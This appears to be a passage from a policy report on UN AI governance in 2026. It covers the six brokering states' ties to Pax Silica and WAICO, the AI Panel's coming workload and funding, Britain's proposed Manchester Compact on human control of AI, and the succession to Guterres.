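| State | UN work it brokered | Pax Silica, late June 2026 | AI Opportunity statement | WAICO, early August 2026 | Vote on the Panel, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Resolution 79/325 | Signed | Probably signed | Not a member | Yes, or not in the tally |
| Spain | Resolution 79/325 | Through the EU only | Unclear | Not a member | Probably yes |
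| Albania | WSIS+20 | Not a member | Unclear | Not a member | Probably yes |
| Kenya | WSIS+20 | Not a member | Unclear | Signed | Yes, or not in the tally |
| El Salvador | 2026 Dialogue | Signed | Probably signed | Not a member | Yes, or not in the tally |
| Estonia | 2026 Dialogue | Observer, and through the EU | Signed | Not a member | Probably yes |

None of the six voted against the Panel's members or abstained, so each either voted yes or did not vote. Spain, Albania and Estonia probably voted yes, since Newsday reported that America's European allies did.

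The column on the AI Opportunity statement is also partly uncertain, because the copy on the Japanese foreign ministry's website refers to "the undersigned" but does not list them. Costa Rica and El Salvador probably signed, since they joined Pax Silica at the summit that produced the statement. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) says that Estonia signed a "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence" on 25 June, which is almost certainly the same text.

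Spain was not among the countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration in June. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU as a whole, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). But Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed as countries at the June summit, so some EU governments evidently wanted their own membership.

The EU's signature can still affect Spain, because the Commission runs trade policy for all 27 members. If cooperation under Pax Silica led to new EU duties on dumped goods, Spanish importers would pay them. But Spain's government has not promised to enforce anything for the group or gained a separate say in it. Estonia, by contrast, has its own observer status and has signed the AI text itself. Albania is outside the EU, so the Commission's signature does not cover it.

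### The reasons they gave

El Salvador explained its membership mainly in terms of investment. Its ambassador in Washington, Milena Mayorga, called it a recognition of the country's progress in digital public services, according to Dinero. She listed data centers, nuclear energy and financial security related to Bitcoin among the areas where El Salvador wants to attract money and talent. The US embassy described the country as a valuable ally in the Western Hemisphere.

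Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, gave more weight to security and influence. He said a digital nation "must keep pace" with a new era in the global economy, and that Estonia was "involved in shaping the decisions". His ministry mentioned unreliable suppliers and the chance of closer cooperation on hardware, minerals and energy. Neither government presented Pax Silica as a replacement for the UN, nor mentioned the Dialogue that its ambassador was about to co-chair.

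Costa Rica's and Kenya's reasons are harder to establish. A January 2026 article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, describes Kenya as wanting to influence the institutions governing AI as well as use the technology. That would fit membership of WAICO, but the article appeared six months before the signing. TICON Africa, an African industry group, argues that WAICO can bring the continent technical expertise and partnerships, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*. Kenya's government may agree, but TICON Africa does not speak for it.

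### Have they lost their neutrality?

The brokers always had allies. Spain, Albania and Estonia all belong to NATO. A broker's membership in a group matters if it changes how the broker drafts or makes other governments less willing to accept the result.

For four of the six brokers, the new groups came too late to affect the drafting. Costa Rica and Spain finished Resolution 79/325 almost four months before Pax Silica existed. Albania and Kenya completed WSIS+20 seven months before anyone signed the WAICO agreement. Only El Salvador and Estonia had a formal tie to either group during their UN work.

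The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting shows little sign of bias toward American positions, since it records support for a UN role and for sustained investment in poorer countries. The co-chairs could still have shown bias in what they left out.

The February vote on the Panel is better evidence because it covers several members of Pax Silica at once. Six governments had founded the group with the United States two months earlier, and none of them joined the United States in voting against the Panel's members. At least at that stage, signing a declaration on supply chains did not commit a government to Washington's position on the UN.

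The appearance of bias may cause more trouble in 2027, when the ambassador of South Korea, a founder of Pax Silica, will co-chair the second Dialogue. Three of the four states chosen to lead the first two Dialogues therefore have a formal tie to the American group, and none was on SESEC's list of WAICO members. China or Russia could cite that imbalance if it disliked a draft of the common understandings. The President of the General Assembly could easily address the complaint by choosing a Pax Silica member and a WAICO member to co-chair a later meeting.

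### A form of insurance

A kinder interpretation is that small states are protecting themselves. At the UN they have a vote and, as brokers, some influence over wording. But the UN has no chips to share and has not found money for its proposed AI fund. Joining a group that might bring investment seems sensible, especially when signing the declaration requires so little of them.

Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* makes this argument about Southeast Asia. It says countries there are hedging between the United States and China, and describes membership as a bet on "visible alignment with Washington" as much as a source of practical benefits. It also finds that Singapore and the Philippines, the region's two signatories, had different reasons for joining, so the argument may not fully apply to Central America or the Baltic.

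Kazakhstan is the clearest case of hedging, since it joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. None of the six brokers has done both. El Salvador and Costa Rica have combined UN work with closer ties to Washington, and Kenya has combined it with closer ties to Beijing. These ties protect them if the UN achieves little, but not if the great power they have chosen becomes less generous.

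Alignment that is valuable because Washington can see it is also visible to other governments. A broker that gets diplomatic credit for joining a group cannot easily ask other UN members to treat its membership as a technicality.

### Do the groups and the UN do different jobs?

The UN Dialogue and Pax Silica mostly do different work on supply chains, since the Dialogue cannot speed chip shipments through customs. Pax Silica has no scientific panel. Chatham House argues that the UN process cannot compete with Pax Silica or WAICO and would be most useful in helping different countries' rules work together.

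In Geneva, less than two weeks after joining Pax Silica, Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning just enough common ground for national AI rules to work together. Chatham House thinks governments could achieve this with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. A Costa Rican company could then reuse much of its safety paperwork abroad. Nothing in the Pax Silica declaration prevents members from supporting the proposal, and the group might benefit from it because it wants to export AI.

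Helberg, however, does not see such a clear division. He told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would "shape" an American alternative to initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He objected to the Compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thinks leads countries to pay for the same things twice, and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead. His remark is not part of the declaration that members signed, but it suggests that Washington may later want the group to take positions on UN texts.

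The overlap is greater with WAICO, whose stated purpose includes global governance. The law professor Magliveras (2026) discusses its founding in terms of a country becoming the world's "norms-setter" on AI. WAICO also plans to build AI skills in developing countries, which is the work most in demand at the UN and for which the UN has very little money. Kenya can accept training from both. But if WAICO pays for courses and computing power while the UN offers a directory of existing ones, Kenyan officials will have a practical reason to take their questions to WAICO first.

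## Whether middle powers can sustain the work

Outside groups such as Pax Silica and the new organization in Shanghai compete with the UN for the brokers' attention, but somebody still has to do the UN's work on AI. All 40 members of the Panel finish their terms on 11 February 2029, 22 days after the next US president takes office on 20 January. The brokers should therefore plan to do nearly all the work of this first cycle without American support.

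### The work due by early 2029

| Task | Date | Money and staff | Votes | Technical access | US consent | Can middle powers supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report of the Panel | 2027 and 2028 | Travel, meetings, a small writing team | None | Needed for frontier AI | Not needed | Yes, apart from evidence that companies hold |
| Dialogue | May 2027 in New York, 2028 in Geneva | Agency staff, travel grants | None | None | Not needed, but New York meetings require US visas | Yes |
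| Common understandings | In time for the Compact's review | Diplomats' time | None, if governments agree | Little | Needed for consensus | Yes, for a modest list |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact | Assembly session opening in September 2027 | Diplomats' time | A majority, if a state calls a vote | None | Needed for consensus | Yes, if Europe and the Group of 77 stay together |
| New Panel | By 11 February 2029 | Staff to screen candidates | A majority | None | Not needed | The votes, but not the list of names |

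Money is the smallest problem in the table, since a few willing governments could cover all these costs. Staff are harder to supply, because the people who coordinate the Panel work for a UN Secretariat that is cutting posts. Governments could partly get around a hiring freeze by using an existing UN scheme to pay for young professionals to work there for a few years.

The Panel also has less than a year to write its next annual report. Under Resolution 79/325 it presents its report at the Dialogue, which moves from July in 2026 to early May in 2027, so its first full report is due about ten months after the preliminary one. If the 2029 Dialogue also takes place in New York in May, a new Panel would have less than three months to write a report. The first Panel needed four and a half months to write its preliminary report, which contained some careless errors.

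The UN General Assembly gave the Panel's members three-year terms but did not stagger them or say whether members can serve again. The next Panel could therefore have 40 new members and no one who knows how the first reports were written. Governments could use the Compact's review to fix this by letting some members serve a second term, or by appointing the new Panel a few months early so that it can prepare.

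Most middle powers can provide everything in the table except technical access. Britain is a partial exception. Its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries were "extremely interested" in the institute's work and that Britain would cooperate with France, Germany and Canada, among others. She also promised to publish best practice on testing models.

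The institute could help the Panel by publishing more of its results, because the Panel may only draw on existing research. But Britain depends on companies to let it test their models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds it unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain will have access to the most powerful systems, which a few American and Chinese companies develop.

### When the climate panel lost American money

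The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988 and reliant on voluntary contributions to a trust fund, shows what other governments can do when the United States stops paying. The United States had long been the largest donor and was giving about $2 million a year when the first Trump administration cut the contribution in 2017.

European governments responded within months. At the climate conference in Bonn that November, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would replace the American money for the IPCC in full from 2018. Britain said it would double its contribution. The American money was a small sum for governments of that size, a little under half of what 21 full-time staff would cost the AI Panel at the rate the UN pays for the Internet Governance Forum's new posts.

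The IPCC kept working, publishing its report on 1.5 °C of warming in October 2018 and completing its sixth full assessment in March 2023. France, Germany and Britain also each supported the office of one of its three working groups during that assessment, paying for staff who helped the scientists organize and edit their chapters. This may be a better model for the AI Panel than a single gift, because a government that hosts an office usually commits to several years of support.

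In its second retreat from the IPCC, the United States cut back its participation as well as its funding. In February 2025 US officials stayed away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA ended a contract for staff who supported a working group co-chaired by NASA's chief scientist. Trump ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026. By then American universities had set up an alliance to nominate scientists for the next assessment, so US experts could still take part. But the IPCC has appealed to members for contributions, cut staff travel and frozen a post, which suggests that its finances remain tight despite other governments' support.

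The comparison gives some hope about funding, but it doesn't hold in other respects. Macron had a known gap to fill in the budget of a respected institution that was almost 30 years old. The AI Panel has never received American money, so no government can win the same credit for replacing it, and the panel has no long record for its supporters to defend.

The AI Panel is also more vulnerable to a single bad year, because it would miss an annual report, while the IPCC spends years on each full assessment and has time to recover. The largest difference is in who holds the evidence. Many governments and universities measure temperatures, ice and sea level and publish most of what they find, so other countries can keep much of the climate record going even though American research cuts damage it. But no European government can replace the results of safety tests that an American company has not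 published.

### A coalition on children's rights

Some governments have started smaller projects alongside the UN process. On 7 July 2026, the second day of the Geneva Dialogue, France, Spain and the UN children's agency launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, which governments could join without anyone else's permission.

The founders of the children's rights coalition give slightly different accounts of it. According to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), 17 states supported it at the launch, including Sweden. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026), dated three days later, lists 18 members but not Sweden. Spain's government (La Moncloa, 2026) describes the coalition as a Spanish initiative supported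 by France, Kenya and the EU, while the French ministry connects it to France's G7 presidency. Several governments evidently want the credit, which may help the coalition last.

Four of the six brokers belong to it: Spain, Kenya, El Salvador and Estonia. So does South Korea, which will co-chair the 2027 Dialogue. The French list doesn't include the United States, China, India or Britain, and only five of the 18 members belong to the Group of 77.

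The members have agreed to aim for AI systems that are safe for children and respect their rights, better coordination among governments and companies, and a say for children themselves. They committed to develop practical guidance, share evidence and bring the work to the next Dialogue. UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) includes technology companies among the participants. Neither UNICEF nor the French ministry mentions any binding duty, budget or deadline for the guidance.

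The child safety pledge that Guterres had proposed the day before is still separate from the coalition's work. The French ministry says it "will find its place" there, which states a plan but does not endorse the pledge's three rules. For parents to notice a difference, members would have to write the rules into their own laws or persuade companies to adopt them, which they could do without a UN vote. The eighteen member countries, including Japan, Brazil and several large EU countries, together have enough customers to make companies take their requests seriously.

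Child protection also gives the coalition a good chance of influencing the common understandings. It stood out among the themes in the Geneva co-chairs' summary, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Center argues that the months before May 2027 will decide whether broad participation leads to political agreement. If the coalition published its guidance before then, the new co-chairs could offer the other governments wording that had already been tested.

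### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is more ambitious but at an earlier stage. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the position to seek a global agreement on AI, and he presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). China might question that description because Britain is a founding member of the American-led Pax Silica.

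Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The core principle in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover incident reporting, independent safety checks and people's ability to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

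Burnham based the appeal on a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) published the exchange in which he read out the institute's finding that companies now use AI to build their next models, which is speeding up development. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

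So far the Manchester Compact is one government's proposal. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, but the other members have not agreed to a text. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

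Waiting for the G20 weakens Britain's case, because Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent safety checks that its own law does not yet require. A minister could reply that a national law might drive companies elsewhere if other countries did not follow. But Britain could still write its bill now and show other countries what it means by an independent check.

The G20 has one clear advantage over the Dialogue because leaders attend and can settle points their diplomats can't. But it normally works by consensus, so the United States could block or dilute a text there, as it can at the UN. South Africa secured a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 when the United States boycotted the summit, but an AI agreement reached that way would leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski,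 2026) accepts that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but says it needs both the United States and China on board.

Also, none of the six brokers is a full member of the G20 in its own right. Spain attends as a permanent guest, the EU represents Estonia and Spain, and the African Union represents Kenya, but Costa Rica and El Salvador are not represented in either way. If Britain wants developing countries to regard the Manchester Compact as more than a rich countries' text, it could take the Compact's wording on incident reporting to the UN Dialogue in May, six months before the summit.

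### How much can they do together?

Writers who favor cooperation among middle powers do not all have the same goal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) accepts that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but argues that together they can "preserve meaningful technological agency". That means keeping a real choice over which technology they use and on what terms, which doesn't require the United States to accept a UN text.

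Governments could pursue this goal largely as customers. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that like-minded middle powers share procurement, standards and verification. If several health ministries bought AI systems together, for example, they could make independent testing a condition of the contract. A company would then have a commercial reason to provide access that the Panel cannot demand.

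Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to work together and that Britain should help them do so. In August, Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) had recommended "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, including during the G20 presidency. It counts any internationally influential country apart from the United States and China as a middle power. A third Chatham House article, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), draws on past cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together.

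British leadership would bring expertise that the smaller brokers lack, but a coalition of willing governments could end up made up of rich countries. France, Germany and Canada, the three countries Kendall named in April, can share test results quickly, but they cannot win a vote in the Assembly without developing countries. In the consultations before Geneva, developing countries gave training and computing power a higher priority than safety.

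In March, Chatham House also published a much gloomier report (2026), which argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible". The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers are struggling with a widening gap in capacity. The report concludes that governments and companies should prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to coordinate after it.

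That may be too pessimistic about modest tasks, since middle powers did create the Panel and fill the meeting rooms in Geneva. But it is a good reason to keep the UN bodies running even if they achieve little in years without a crisis. In a crisis, governments would find it easier to use an existing panel and a familiar meeting than to negotiate new ones, provided the staff were still there.

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the Group of 77, doubted that the work could go beyond discussion. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that a larger UN role would require convincing the US government and its allies to value the institution, and he called this "an extremely uphill task". He saw the Compact's review, in 2027 or 2028, as governments' only opportunity to give the Panel and the Dialogue more power to work on norms.

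His judgment is consistent with the table above if the aim is to control frontier AI, but it is too harsh on the reports, the meetings and the appointment of a new Panel, which depend more on money and votes than on American goodwill. American allies are also less united than his remark might suggest, since most of them supported the Panel in February.

Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, favors a narrower role for the UN, focused on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. She told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle what they can themselves, and that regional bodies or industry could deal with some of the rest.

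Her proposal suits middle powers because AI incidents can harm people in any country. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, Kenya can investigate and warn other governments without asking Washington. A common reporting form would let officials see whether the same system had failed elsewhere. They would still miss failures that stay within the company developing the system, and somebody would have to pay for a small team to receive and compare the reports. Even so, this would be a more useful priority for 2027 than a general statement that AI should be safe.

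In January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij proposed a much more ambitious plan, a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes that governments would develop over the first two Dialogues. One annex would set up a common framework for testing frontier models, with rules on what developers must disclose. The first Dialogue ended in a co-chairs' summary, so governments are very unlikely to negotiate all six annexes by May. They might agree on part of the annex on making national rules compatible, for which Camelli and de Mooij suggest shared templates.

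### Developers ask to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies gave these governments an unexpected opportunity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

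Oweke thought the calls would create political momentum and bring the companies into more contact with the UN, but would not change anything material there in the short run. He complained that technology companies had asked governments to act together on safety and then "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it. Some companies have joined other UN activities, however. People from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the more than 40 founding members of an AI commission that the ITU launched in July. Its first meeting called for action on trust, access and practical uses.

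The calls matter most for technical access, because the companies can provide it without a treaty or a vote. The companies could send the Panel their incident reports, let it cite safety tests they now keep private, and let testers from several countries examine a model before release. If developers agreed to slow down, each would want proof that its rivals were keeping to the agreement, and Britain's institute is one obvious candidate to help check.

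All four executives run American-owned companies, so a deal among them would not bind Chinese developers. Each company would also lose business if it slowed down alone. The United States has not changed its position on the UN. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has served on a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI development. Until the companies hand over evidence, their appeals strengthen middle powers' argument but give them no new way to act on it.

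### A successor to Guterres

The UN may also enter 2027 under a leader with different priorities. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council had not agreed on a successor by the start of that month. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favor and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the votes against her came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana had eight votes each.

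*UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the US ambassador had already urged candidates without enough support to step aside. The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to agree, as *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) noted in October.

Grynspan is a former vice president of Costa Rica, which helped broker Resolution 79/325. She heads UNCTAD, which is on Trump's withdrawal list, but neither fact shows how she would handle AI.

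The change of Secretary-General threatens some of the UN's AI work more than the rest. The Panel and the Dialogue are based on an Assembly resolution, so a new Secretary-General must support them regardless of personal views. The child safety pledge and the $3 billion fund depend much more on Guterres's own advocacy. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the initiatives his successor inherits, along with the capacity-building network and a project on the environmental effects of AI. It calls building on these initiatives a key task for the next Secretary-General, who could let any of them fade by giving it less time and fewer staff.

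Governments that value these projects can protect them by taking them over. The coalition on children's rights could adopt the pledge, and the countries that promised to contribute to the network could agree on who will run it. Nobody has offered to take over the fund.

The Secretary-General's greatest power over the Panel is selecting its members. The United States cannot veto those selections, but it can veto the appointment of the next Secretary-General, who will make them. The first selection took more than five months from the adoption of the resolution to the publication of the list. To have a new Panel ready by February 2029, the next Secretary-General would need to invite applications by about September 2028, just as the Assembly session that may rewrite the Panel's terms ends.
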